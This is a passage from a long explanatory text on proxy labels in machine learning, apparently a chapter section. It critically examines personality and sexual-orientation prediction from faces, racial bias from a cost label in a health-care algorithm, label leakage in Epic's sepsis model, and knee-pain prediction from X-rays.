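One remedy is to show the language model some interviews that people have already rated. Shan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Cross-Protocol Personality Assessment with LLMs*, using examples from one set of interviews to score another set with different questions. The average squared error was 44% lower than with the best method that used no examples, and 17% lower when they swapped the two sets. But the target was again human ratings, and squared error also falls if the model merely learns from the examples how generous the raters tend to be. The improvement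 therefore need not mean that the model ranks people more accurately.

*AVI-Personality* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer dataset that allows better comparisons. It contains interviews with 646 people who applied for a fictitious management traineeship, along with self-reports, ratings by trained observers, recruiters' ratings of interview performance and cognitive test scores. A researcher could use it to check whether a model's score for conscientiousness is more closely related to self-reported conscientiousness or to cognitive ability. Because the job was fictitious, the dataset has no measure of job performance.

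Sylvara, Wang and colleagues, in *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, came closer to measuring behaviour at work. A chatbot interviewed 130 students and 88 working adults, and a language model scored their typed answers. The scores agreed moderately with human ratings but distinguished poorly between traits. Adding them to self-reported personality improved predictions of organisational citizenship, meaning helpful behaviour beyond a job's formal duties. This outcome was also self-reported, rather than assessed by a supervisor or customer.

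*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) tested how well language models predict people's decisions rather than their trait scores. A model given a full hour of interview predicted a particular person's decisions no better than a model given no information about that person. Follow-up questions in the interview did not improve these predictions. They did add some information about self-reported personality type, though the sample was small.

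## Character traits predicted from photographs of faces

A photograph contains much less information for a model than an interview, but researchers can collect far more photographs. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) used software to score the Big Five traits from the LinkedIn photographs of 96,000 people with a Master of Business Administration (MBA) degree. They found that these scores, which they called the "Photo Big 5", predict the rank of a person's business school, pay, job changes and career advancement. They describe the scores' predictive power as comparable to that of race, attractiveness or educational background.

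An earlier version of the paper (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2025) gives detailed results for 70,593 men and 26,316 women. The economists weighted the five scores to predict pay in the first job after the degree, ranked people by the weighted sum, and compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth. Controlling only for graduation year, they found a gap in predicted pay of 8.4% for men and 11.8% for women.

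On their own, the scores explained 0.1% of the variance in school rank among men and 1.2% among women, so one can infer little about any individual from them. The method also produces a gap even when the scores are unrelated to pay, because weights fitted to people's pay also fit chance patterns in it. In a separate sample from a few top schools, the gap among 217 women was about 16%, although none of the five scores had a statistically significant relationship with their pay. Chance has much less effect in the main sample because that sample is so large.

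The pay figures are also predictions. Revelio Labs, a data company, estimated them from each person's job title, employer, location, experience and seniority. The scores therefore predict what kind of job a person has, and can't show whether they earn more than a colleague in the same position.

### The model behind the scores

The graduates did not take a personality test, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, so nobody can check the scores against test answers. The evidence that the scores measure personality comes from the model that produced them. *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images* (Kachur, Osin and colleagues, 2020) describes the original version of the model, and Guenzel and colleagues used an update trained on 128,453 people.

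Kachur and colleagues recruited Russian-speaking volunteers through social network advertisements and offered them a free personality report. The volunteers answered a 75-item questionnaire and uploaded photographs of themselves. After screening, 12,447 people and 31,367 photographs remained. One neural network, trained to recognise the same person in different photographs, turned each face into 128 numbers. A second network learned to predict the questionnaire scores from those numbers. The labels were therefore self-reports, which the models of video interviews had predicted less well than they predicted interviewers' ratings.

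The table shows how the model's scores correlated with the questionnaire answers of 505 men and 740 women held out from training. The last two columns come from the supplement by Kachur and colleagues.

| Trait the model predicted | Same trait, men | Same trait, women | Self-reported conscientiousness, men | Self-reported conscientiousness, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
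| Conscientiousness | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Extraversion | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Neuroticism | 0.21 | 0.28 | −0.18 | −0.28 |
| Openness | 0.19 | 0.14 | −0.09 | −0.16 |

The model's scores had an average correlation of 0.24 with questionnaire scores for the same trait. At that correlation, the model would correctly identify which of two random people scores higher on a trait about 58% of the time. Kachur and colleagues point out that strangers' ratings have correlations between −0.01 and 0.29 with self-reports, so the model does at least as well as a typical stranger. But even for conscientiousness, the model's score and the questionnaire share only about 13% of their variance. Anything else in the photographs that affects the scores could also be related to pay.

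The agreeableness score was more closely related to self-reported conscientiousness than to self-reported agreeableness. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the score still lacks evidence of discriminant validity. Perhaps the photographs contain cues to conscientiousness and few to agreeableness. The two traits correlate at about 0.4 in the questionnaire, so a model can predict agreeableness to some extent by predicting conscientiousness.

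Kachur and colleagues asked for neutral expressions and no make-up, and removed photographs in which the head was turned too far. They acknowledge that some make-up, slight expressions and other choices remained, and that they could not separate the effects of these from those of facial structure. Age may be another cue, because people tend to become more conscientious as they get older. The volunteers were aged 18 to 60, and the paper describes no adjustment for age. A model that only estimated age might therefore predict conscientiousness to some extent.

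The LinkedIn results give another reason for doubt. The next table shows how the traits correlated among men in the volunteers' questionnaires, in the original model's scores for the same volunteers, and in the updated model's scores for the MBA graduates.

| Pair of traits, men | Questionnaire | Original model, volunteers | Updated model, LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | 0.41 | 0.55 | −0.30 |
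| Agreeableness and extraversion | 0.32 | 0.34 | −0.40 |
| Conscientiousness and extraversion | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Conscientiousness and openness | −0.12 | −0.40 | 0.64 |
| Extraversion and openness | 0.25 | −0.09 | 0.74 |

In the questionnaire, agreeable men tended to be conscientious and extraverted, but the LinkedIn scores had the opposite pattern. Some of the men's scores probably mainly reflect something other than the traits they are named after, since differences between American business graduates and Russian volunteers seem unlikely to reverse several of these relationships. The women's scores were closer to the questionnaire, though the correlation between extraversion and neuroticism was 0.24 on LinkedIn and −0.40 in the questionnaire.

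### Other reasons why a face might predict pay

A personality score from a photograph can predict pay without measuring personality. Attractive people tend to earn more, and people from wealthy families may have both better photographs and better connections. Any visible feature related to pay can make the score predictive.

Guenzel and colleagues tried to remove several such influences by controlling for race, attractiveness, facial expression, glasses, blurriness, apparent age, signs of photo editing, and age at graduation. Among men, the pay gap was 10.9% with controls for graduation year and race, and fell to 4.6% with added controls for attractiveness and the characteristics of the photograph. Much of what the men's scores had predicted was therefore related to how they looked or how they were photographed. This is clearest for the agreeableness score. An increase of one standard deviation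 was associated with 3.5% higher pay before these added controls, 1.2% after them, and 0.1% after also controlling for age.

With all these controls, plus one for business school, the gap was 4.3% for men and 4.7% for women. For comparison, the gap between Black and White graduates was 3.5% for men and 7.3% for women. But the economists did not control for hairstyle, make-up, camera angle, body weight or family background. Software also measured most of the controls imperfectly, so controlling for them removes only part of their influence. For example, the software's racial categories had correlations of only 0.51 to 0.77 with students' self-reported race.

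Academic ability is a less likely explanation. In the sample from top schools, the scores had mostly weak correlations with grades and admission test results, and controlling for these barely changed the pay gap. The scores were also fairly stable over time. For 273 people, the researchers had a second photograph from a school directory, taken eight years earlier on average, and the two sets of scores were closely related. This shows that the scores capture something lasting, but it could be attractiveness or face shape rather than character.

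Guenzel and colleagues suggest, but do not test, three ways in which faces and personality might be linked. Genes may influence both, and so may hormones before and after birth. The third is social feedback. For example, people expect adults with childlike faces to be warm and submissive, and being treated that way may make those adults more agreeable. Social feedback could also explain the pay results without any link to personality. If employers prefer people who look competent, a face can raise someone's pay whatever their character.

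Some of the results resemble earlier findings from questionnaires. School rank was positively related to the conscientiousness score and negatively related to the extraversion score, and people who scored high on agreeableness and conscientiousness stayed longer in their first job. Guenzel and colleagues later reported that people tend to enter occupations where their traits are valued, and earn more when their traits suit the job. This is better evidence that the scores measure personality than a general pay gap would be, because attractiveness alone would probably not help different people in different jobs. Still, the same pattern would appear if employers hired salespeople who look outgoing and accountants who look careful.

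The size of the correlations gives a rough check on whether the scores predict school rank only through personality. If they do, their correlation with rank equals their correlation with personality multiplied by the correlation between personality and rank. The women's five scores together correlate at about 0.11 with rank (the square root of 0.012). If they correlate at 0.36 with the relevant mix of traits, which was the original model's best result for a single trait, that mix would have to correlate at about 0.30 with rank. Among the students in the video interviews, self-reported conscientiousness correlated less strongly than that with grades. A correlation of 0.30 is possible, and the updated model may be more accurate, but other influences probably contribute. For men, the required correlation is only about 0.09, so this check gives no reason to doubt that the scores predict rank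 only through personality.

Guenzel and colleagues say their study should not be read as support for using such scores in hiring. But in an article for HSE University, where one of the original model's developers worked, Kuznetsov (2020) recommended the method for screening out "unscrupulous people" in the mass recruitment of taxi drivers, salespeople and cleaners.

A developer can also train a model on people's impressions and describe its output as a prediction of those impressions. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Knowing You at First Glance*, using internet users' votes on the personality types of people in large face datasets. They call the output "apparent personality", a weaker claim than measuring personality itself. The model's agreement with the votes averaged 71% across four either-or questions, such as whether someone is introverted or extraverted. The votes may not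 be pure first impressions, because the photographs came mostly from celebrity collections and voters may have known the people from films or interviews.

### Sexual orientation and self-presentation

In 2017 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University reported that a model could distinguish gay from straight people in photographs from a US dating site. The label was the orientation that people gave in their profiles, where they had little reason to lie, so it was probably a much closer proxy for the construct than a personality questionnaire is. Critics mainly disputed which cues the model used and whether its success supported a theory about the origins of sexual orientation.

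The data consisted of 35,326 photographs of 14,776 people, according to the broadcaster KQED. Given one photograph of a gay person and one of a straight person, the model identified which was which 81% of the time for men and 71% for women. With five photographs of each person, the figures rose to 91% and 83%. Human judges reached 61% and 54% with one photograph of each person. Accuracy on such pairs can be a misleading guide to the model's performance in a population where most people are straight. In their *Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang describe a sample of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, with five photographs each. Of the 100 men the model rated most likely to be gay, 47 were gay.

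Wang and Kosinski found that gay men's faces were on average more feminine than straight men's, and lesbians' faces more masculine than straight women's. They connected this to the prenatal hormone theory, which holds that unusual exposure to male hormones in the womb affects both facial structure and sexual orientation. Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024) recount in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* that Wang and Kosinski claimed "strong support" for the theory in a preprint, but in the published paper said only that their results were consistent with it. Kosinski and Wang now say that their study was not about the origins of orientation, and that the agreement with the theory supports the validity of their classifier.

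That support is limited. When Wang and Kosinski used a model trained only to distinguish men from women, it identified gay men with 57% accuracy and lesbians with 58%. So femininity and masculinity, as that model measured them, explain only a small part of the main model's success. Even this part might not come from facial structure, because a model of gender may also respond to make-up or camera angle.

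In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell looked for simpler explanations by asking 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions. Lesbians wore eyeshadow much less often than straight women, and gay men and women were more likely to wear glasses and to like how they looked in them. Among men under 31, straight men were 75% more likely to have a beard, goatee or moustache. Wang and Kosinski had suggested that hormones might explain gay men's fainter facial hair, but in the survey, men in their 40s who were attracted to men had as much facial hair as other men.

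Agüera y Arcas and colleagues then tried to guess orientation from the survey answers. In pairs of women where one was lesbian, a rule based only on eyeshadow was right 63% of the time. Adding six questions about make-up, lipstick, hair length, glasses and outdoor work raised accuracy to 70%, close to the model's 71%. Guessing that the taller woman was the lesbian was right only 51% of the time.

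Camera angle could explain some of the apparent differences in facial structure. A selfie taken from slightly below makes the chin look larger and the nose and forehead smaller, features that Wang and Kosinski described as masculine. In their composite images, the nostrils were more visible in straight men than in gay men, and less visible in straight women than in lesbians. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues inferred that straight men tend to hold the camera low, straight women tend to hold it high, and gay people tend to hold it level.

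The survey shows that self-presentation alone could produce about the same accuracy as the model reached for women, but it doesn't show that the model used those cues. The essay also gives no comparable figure for men, whose orientation the model predicted more accurately.

Kosinski and Wang replied that they had used software designed to recognise the same person in different photographs, so it should largely ignore passing features such as pose. But Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite tests in which the same software's output was enough to tell whether a person was smiling with 92% accuracy, and which faces were turned to the right with 100% accuracy. Kosinski and Wang also reported that the outline of the face alone gave an accuracy of over 70% for men and over 60% for women. This rules out make-up and glasses as the only cues, but camera angle also changes the outline. Their test on Facebook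 photographs has the same problem, because people also choose which pictures of themselves to post there. In one study, human judges recognised gay men about 58% of the time from social media pictures, but only 52% of the time from pictures that friends had posted.

Later studies replicated the prediction but did not settle why it works. Leuner's *A Replication Study* (2019) used new dating profiles from several countries and again found that models outperformed people. Head pose was not related to orientation in these data, and the models still worked after controls for facial hair and eyewear, which counts against some of the critics' explanations. But a model could also predict orientation from images so blurred that little remained except the main colours of the face and background, which is difficult to explain by the shape of the jaw or nose. *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images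 Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), a second replication, by a different Wang, favours the critics' interpretation in its title.

Kosinski and Wang argue that the threat to privacy remains even if grooming and lifestyle explain all of the model's success. They are right, because a government that wants to identify gay people can use a prediction without knowing why it works.

### Accuracy as evidence about a hidden trait

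Photographs with different labels can differ for reasons unrelated to the people in them. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang reported that a neural network could distinguish "criminals" from other Chinese men with 89.51% accuracy, using fewer than 2,000 identity photographs, and they took this as evidence that faces reveal criminality. They had obtained the criminals' photographs from police sources and the others from the internet, so the model could have used any difference between the two sources to tell the groups apart. Andrews and colleagues note that in the six published examples, the criminals wore dark T-shirts and looked older and unhappy, while the other men wore white collars and jackets and smiled.

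Andrews and colleagues object to this step in all such studies. They accept that the classifiers are accurate and that the patterns often hold in new data. But some patterns in any dataset come from the world and others from how people collected and labelled the data. A classifier uses any pattern that helps it predict, so its accuracy can't show which of the several causal explanations that fit the result is correct.

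Suppose someone thinks the hormone and self-presentation explanations are equally likely, and that a classifier would have a 90% chance of succeeding under either one. If the classifier succeeds, the two explanations remain equally likely. Its success is evidence only against explanations under which success was improbable, such as the view that photographs contain no information about orientation.

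Andrews and colleagues answer the objection that a robust correlation must reflect something real by saying that they dispute only the interpretation of the correlation. A better objection is that accuracy can help researchers choose between explanations if they remove the cues that one explanation relies on. If a model still predicts a trait accurately from photographs taken under identical conditions, without make-up or glasses, self-presentation becomes a less likely explanation.

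Andrews and colleagues reject this, at least for claims about a shared biological cause, because some confounds would always remain. They hold that only biological evidence of a mechanism could support such claims. That is a reasonable standard for the hormone theory but too strict for a measure of personality. Scores from standardised photographs, like early thermometers, could be trusted before anyone knew why they worked, if they agreed with questionnaires, ratings by friends and later behaviour, and distinguished between traits. The Photo Big 5 does not yet have this evidence. Whether a score could be useful without it is a separate question.

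A 2024 study by Kosinski, Wang and a colleague used standardised photographs to predict students' political orientation. It tried to control for grooming, posture and expression, and reached a correlation of 0.22. Andrews and colleagues point out that the model relied mainly on the eyebrows, nostrils, lips and edge of the jaw, whose apparent shape changes most when a person tilts their head. Kosinski's team had told the students to hold their chins at a right angle to their bodies, but some probably did not do so exactly. If liberals and conservatives tend to hold their heads differently, the photographs contain a cue to politics that comes from posture rather than facial structure. Andrews and colleagues recommend that future studies use a bite bar, which participants grip with their teeth to keep their heads still.

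## Medical algorithms trained on spending, treatment and radiologists' grades

Hospitals keep several records of the same patient, such as what the care cost, what doctors ordered and what the laboratory found, so researchers can often train a model on one record and check it against another. They can't check a character score from a photograph this way, because there is no agreed reference measure of character.

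### Future spending as a label for medical need

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest of these tools, using data from an academic hospital. Industry estimates at the time were that such tools scored roughly 200 million people a year.

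The model predicted each patient's medical spending from the previous year's insurance claims. Spending was the proxy label for the construct of interest, need for care. The model's inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and past costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored in the top 3%, and it asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th percentile.

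The sample was 43,539 white and 6,079 Black insured patients from 2013 to 2015. Obermeyer and colleagues counted each patient's active chronic illnesses as a reference measure. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 illnesses and white patients averaged 3.8.

That count includes only illnesses that doctors had diagnosed, so the researchers also compared laboratory results and vital signs. At equal scores, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. Their average blood sugar, measured by the HbA1c test, was 0.6 percentage points higher, a difference associated with 30% higher mortality in earlier research.

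However, a developer who checked the model's predictions of cost, the label it was trained on, separately for each race would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

Both results are possible because Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. For example, if each illness added $2,000 to a white patient's yearly costs and $1,600 to a Black patient's, a white patient with four illnesses and a Black patient with five would both cost $8,000. A model that predicted spending perfectly would give them the same score.

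Average costs alone do not show this difference. Black patients in the sample cost 12% more than white patients on average, but they had 58% more chronic illnesses. Their care also involved less spending on specialists and inpatient surgery, and more on emergency visits and dialysis.

Obermeyer and colleagues discuss several possible reasons. Even insured patients may lack transport, time off work or child care, and these problems are more common among poorer people. Doctors may treat Black patients differently, and Black patients may trust the health system less. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

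Whatever the reasons, the label error depends on the patient's group, as it did for the night-shift workers with harsher managers. The model learned this error even without race as an input, because past costs reflected the lower spending on Black patients.

### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction to estimate how many Black patients the score had left out. They replaced white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and white patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

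A real model would probably produce a smaller change, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model has to predict, and never replaced anyone with a sicker white patient. For a more realistic test, the researchers trained three new models on the same kind of claims data, each with a different label. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic illnesses that would flare up during the year.

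The table shows what share of each outcome came from the 3% of patients each model scored highest, and what share of those patients were Black. All figures are for patients held out from training.

| Training label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic illnesses | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
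| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, so a developer who judged all three by total costs would choose the one that was worst at identifying illness. The patients selected by the model trained on illness accounted for 18.2% of avoidable costs, compared with 18.7% for the model trained on total costs. Avoidable costs matter because care-management programmes save money mainly by preventing medical crises. Choosing the illness label would nearly double the share of Black patients selected, with little loss of potential savings.

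The number of recorded chronic illnesses is also a proxy for need. If Black patients see specialists less often, some of their illnesses may go unrecorded, and a model trained on this count would still underestimate their need. The programme's goal also rests on the assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from extra care, which the study did not test. A patient with many stable illnesses may benefit less than one with a single uncontrolled illness.

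Doctors made most of the enrolment decisions and could have corrected for the scores, but their review removed only a small part of the bias. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose patients at random from those with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illnesses from the same score groups would have raised the share to 26.9%.

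The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the inputs and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

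This experiment shows that a developer can remove most of such a bias by changing the label. The researchers planned to include the improvement in a later version of the product. In June 2026, the health policy organisation KFF published an interview with Obermeyer about the industry's progress, titled *Is AI (Still) Biased?* There is little published evidence about how many health systems now select patients with a different label.

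### Why adding race can make a cost model worse

If a model predicts a label less accurately for one group, a common remedy is to include group membership as an input. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) shows how this can backfire. It uses synthetic insurance records that Obermeyer's team released, which imitate the hospital's data.

The first model was trained to predict spending without using race. At the 55th percentile of its scores, white patients cost more than Black patients, while Black patients had more chronic illnesses. Adding race to the model closed the gap in cost but widened the gap in illness. To match the lower spending on Black patients, the new model lowered their scores, so a Black patient had to be even sicker to reach the same score as a white patient.

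If the label had measured need equally well in both groups, the same change could have made the scores fairer. Whether a model should use race therefore depends partly on whether the label is biased.

Mhasawade and colleagues define an unbiased proxy by what causes it. Spending, which is affected by health, would be an unbiased proxy for health if it did not depend on race among people with the same health. They treat the number of chronic illnesses as unbiased in this sense, so they use it to check whether spending is biased.

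This check is more reliable when it finds a gap than when it finds none. If two groups with equal scores differ on an unbiased proxy that health influences, their health must differ too. But random error in the proxy can hide a real difference. In a simulation with 10,000 cases, a model trained on a biased label showed a smaller gap between groups when researchers checked it against the noisier of two unbiased labels.

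The method also requires knowing that at least one label is unbiased. Mhasawade and colleagues leave open how to detect bias when no such label exists. For the hospital, laboratory results are useful because they are less likely than illness counts to share the errors in spending records.

### Sepsis alerts and doctors' suspicions

Spending reflects the care patients receive as well as how sick they are. So does much of the data in a hospital record, because a test or drug appears there only after someone orders it. A model meant to warn doctors about a disease may instead learn to detect when they already suspect it.

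Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Prompt treatment saves lives, so an early warning would be valuable. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, offers a widely used model that updates each hospital patient's sepsis risk score every 20 minutes. The model is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a score for a yes-or-no outcome.

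Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the model on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved patients developing sepsis. They took each patient's highest score before a given moment and calculated the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, which is 0.5 for a model no better than chance.

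They also recorded when doctors first ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for infection in the blood) or a lactate test (which can show that organs lack oxygen). Any of these orders may mean a doctor already suspects sepsis. The table shows how the results changed as the researchers excluded later scores. The last two columns use the hospital's alert threshold.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
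|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before a blood culture order | 0.53 | – | 6% |
| Before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first figure includes scores from after the patient had developed sepsis, when an early warning was no longer possible. The second comes from the usual test of an early warning, but doctors often act before a patient meets the criteria for sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, they had placed at least one of the four orders by then. Before any of these orders, the model did no better than chance, and about 5% of patients flagged at random would also have had sepsis.

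A model can gain a lot of its measured accuracy from doctors' orders. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and doctors order blood cultures for 40 of them and for 95 of the other 950. A model that uses only the presence of an order would have an AUROC of 0.85. It would flag 80% of the sepsis cases but be of no use to the doctors, since it would only identify patients for whom they had already ordered the test. Before the doctors placed those orders, its AUROC would be 0.5.

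Models learn to use such cues because they help predict the label. A doctor can notice that a patient looks confused or grey, and the order records this judgment in a form the model can use. Epic's model used antibiotics as a cue. *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes a news release in which Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suggested that some of the model's data encode clinicians' suspicion, perhaps unintentionally. Computer scientists call this *label leakage* because a cue reveals part of the answer the model is supposed to predict.

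The label can also depend on what doctors do. Kamran and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis if the case met either of two official definitions. One of them, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, uses a blood culture and several days of antibiotics as evidence of infection. That definition excludes patients whose infections doctors missed, so a model trained on such labels would learn to classify similar patients as not having sepsis.

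### How much of the drop comes from leakage

Predicting sepsis earlier is harder even for a model that ignores doctors' orders, because less information is available. The typical patient with sepsis had 79 orders on record when they met the sepsis criteria, but only 22 at the first order that suggested treatment. Kamran and colleagues therefore compared patients with similar amounts of data. Epic's model still did worse before treatment began, although the difference was smaller for patients with more data.

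They also built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria to 0.51 for those made before treatment. The AUROC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, from 0.62 to 0.47. On this rough comparison, reliance on doctors' orders explains less than half of the drop for Epic's model, and the difficulty of early prediction explains the rest.

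The scoring method may also have made the early results look worse. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria about five hours after admission, so their highest early score came from a short period. Patients without sepsis who never received one of the orders could have scores from a stay of several days, which gave them more chances for a high score. This might help explain the AUROC below 0.5, which means that sepsis patients tended to score slightly lower than the others.

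Neither point makes the model a useful early warning, but they do mean that removing orders from the inputs would not be enough to create one, as the simple model shows. In University of Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Donna Tjandra, another of the researchers, says that evaluators should consider when a prediction arrives in a clinician's work. Two models with the same accuracy over a whole stay can differ greatly in how often they give a doctor new information.

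Epic's spokesperson replied that other hospitals had studied the same model in different workflows and published evidence of better patient outcomes. The reply is fair in principle, because an alert might speed up treatment even when a doctor already has some suspicion of sepsis. But Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which the model did not shorten the time until sepsis patients received antibiotics. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (May 2026) still described the model's effect in practice as hard to evaluate.

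Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and reduced its reliance on antibiotic orders. The Michigan data predate that change, so they do not show how well the newer version works.

Other developers have tried to avoid the problem by choosing when and for whom a model makes predictions. Belfer summarises a study of more than 2.3 million children's visits to emergency departments. Its models used vital signs, age, urgency at arrival and medical complexity from the first four hours to predict sepsis within 48 hours, before the children's organs began to fail. Their AUROC was at least 0.9. This design tests early prediction better than scores from a whole stay do, but doctors may already have suspected sepsis in some of the children.

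The Sepsis ImmunoScore was the first AI sepsis software that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised. Its developers studied only adults for whom a doctor had already ordered a blood culture, so the model could not gain accuracy by detecting the order. The software can help a doctor judge how serious a suspected infection is, but it can't find patients whose infection nobody has suspected.

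### Knee pain and radiologists' grades

Better records can also change what researchers believe about the old label. Radiologists usually grade knee osteoarthritis, the gradual breakdown of the joint, from X-rays using the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4 and was developed decades ago from studies of white British people. Black patients report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. Either something outside the knee, such as stress, adds to their pain, or the grade misses some of the damage.

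*Better Measuring Stick*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes an attempt by Jure Leskovec, Obermeyer and colleagues to settle the question. In a study published in 2021, they trained a neural network to predict patients' reported pain from knee X-rays. Earlier automated systems had mostly tried to reproduce the radiologists' grade, so they could miss whatever the grade left out.

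The data came from 4,172 Americans aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Patients answered a questionnaire about pain in each knee during activities such as straightening the leg, and their answers gave a score from 0 to 100. The team trained the network on 2,877 patients and tested it on the other 1,295. Reported pain was the main label, but the team also trained the network to predict the radiologists' grade and 18 other features the radiologists had recorded, to guide it towards medically relevant parts of the image.

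Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than those of other patients, almost all of whom were white. The gap was 9.7 points among patients whose X-rays received the same severity grade from radiologists, and 6.1 points among patients whose X-rays received the same severity score from the network. The grade thus explained 9% of the gap, and the network's score explained 43%. The table includes the gaps by income and education.

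| Groups compared | Gap in pain score | Explained by radiologists' grade | Explained by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9% | 43% |
| Income below and above $50,000 | 4.2 | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 8% | 30% |

The network predicted an individual's pain poorly. Its scores explained 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grade. A score can explain much of the average difference between two groups and still miss most of the differences between people.

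### A better label or a different construct

Reported knee pain depends on more than damage to the knee. Stress, poor sleep and low mood can make pain worse, and people answer questionnaires differently. *Comparing image analysis approaches versus expert readers*, from 2018, found that X-ray features identified people with consistent knee pain more accurately after the researchers excluded those with pain in many parts of the body. Some reports of knee pain therefore seem to reflect a more general problem that a knee X-ray can't show.

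Training on X-rays averages out the part of this error that is unrelated to anything visible in the image, so the network's score is closer to the average pain of patients with similar X-rays than to the pain a particular patient feels. Outside causes can still affect the score if they are correlated with a visible feature.

Race itself could be such a feature. If the network predicted more pain because bone shape or image quality indicated that a patient was probably Black, its scores would explain part of the racial gap even if the extra pain came entirely from stress. Leskovec's team checked that the network still predicted pain after they controlled for race, and that it predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial group. These checks show that the network learned more than race, but they do not rule out that it also used race.

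In a stronger test, the team trained networks without any Black patients, so the networks could not learn from their examples that Black patients report more pain. These networks still explained about 21% of the racial gap in pain, 2.3 times as much as the radiologists' grade did. Networks trained on equally large but racially diverse sets explained about 44%, or 4.9 times as much as the grade.

The 21% is therefore the safer estimate of what painful features of the knee explain, although even these features could be related to causes outside the knee, such as body weight. The rest of the improvement has two possible explanations. Black patients may have kinds of knee damage that are rare in other patients, and the network can learn to recognize these only from examples. Or the network may have learned from the diverse training set to associate signs of race with pain. The team could not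 determine which features the network used, so it is unclear from the study how much of the remaining gap comes from the knee.

Later outcomes give some evidence that the network found real damage. Among patients with equal pain at the start, those whose score was one standard deviation worse had about 50% higher odds of severe pain at later visits. Among patients with the same starting radiologists' grade, the score also predicted a worsening of that grade. This effect was small, but it is especially useful evidence because the outcome was not a pain report.

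The radiologists' grade is a reasonable label for studying how bone and cartilage change, but pain is closer to what matters in a decision about knee replacement, which patients have mainly to relieve pain. Doctors are more likely to offer the operation to patients with severe damage on X-rays. In a simulation that required both severe pain and severe damage, 11% of Black patients' knees qualified when the grade measured damage, and 22% when the network did.

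No one knows whether those additional patients would benefit from surgery. The study did not compare surgical outcomes between people with high and low network scores, and earlier trials had not shown that the benefit depends on how the knee looks on an X-ray. A trial comparing those outcomes would be a better test of the score than its agreement with pain reports or radiologists' grades.

Later research has not settled the question. *Special issue imaging and pain*, a February 2026 journal editorial, discusses a review by Bayramoglu and colleagues of why AI has had little effect on routine care for osteoarthritis. The obstacles include pain questionnaires that fail to capture the psychological and social sides of symptoms. *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*, a large 2026 study, measured damage with a neural network's version of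 the Kellgren–Lawrence grade. Its data included no psychological or social measures, so it could not test whether stress explains the remaining differences in pain.

### Labels that happen to be available

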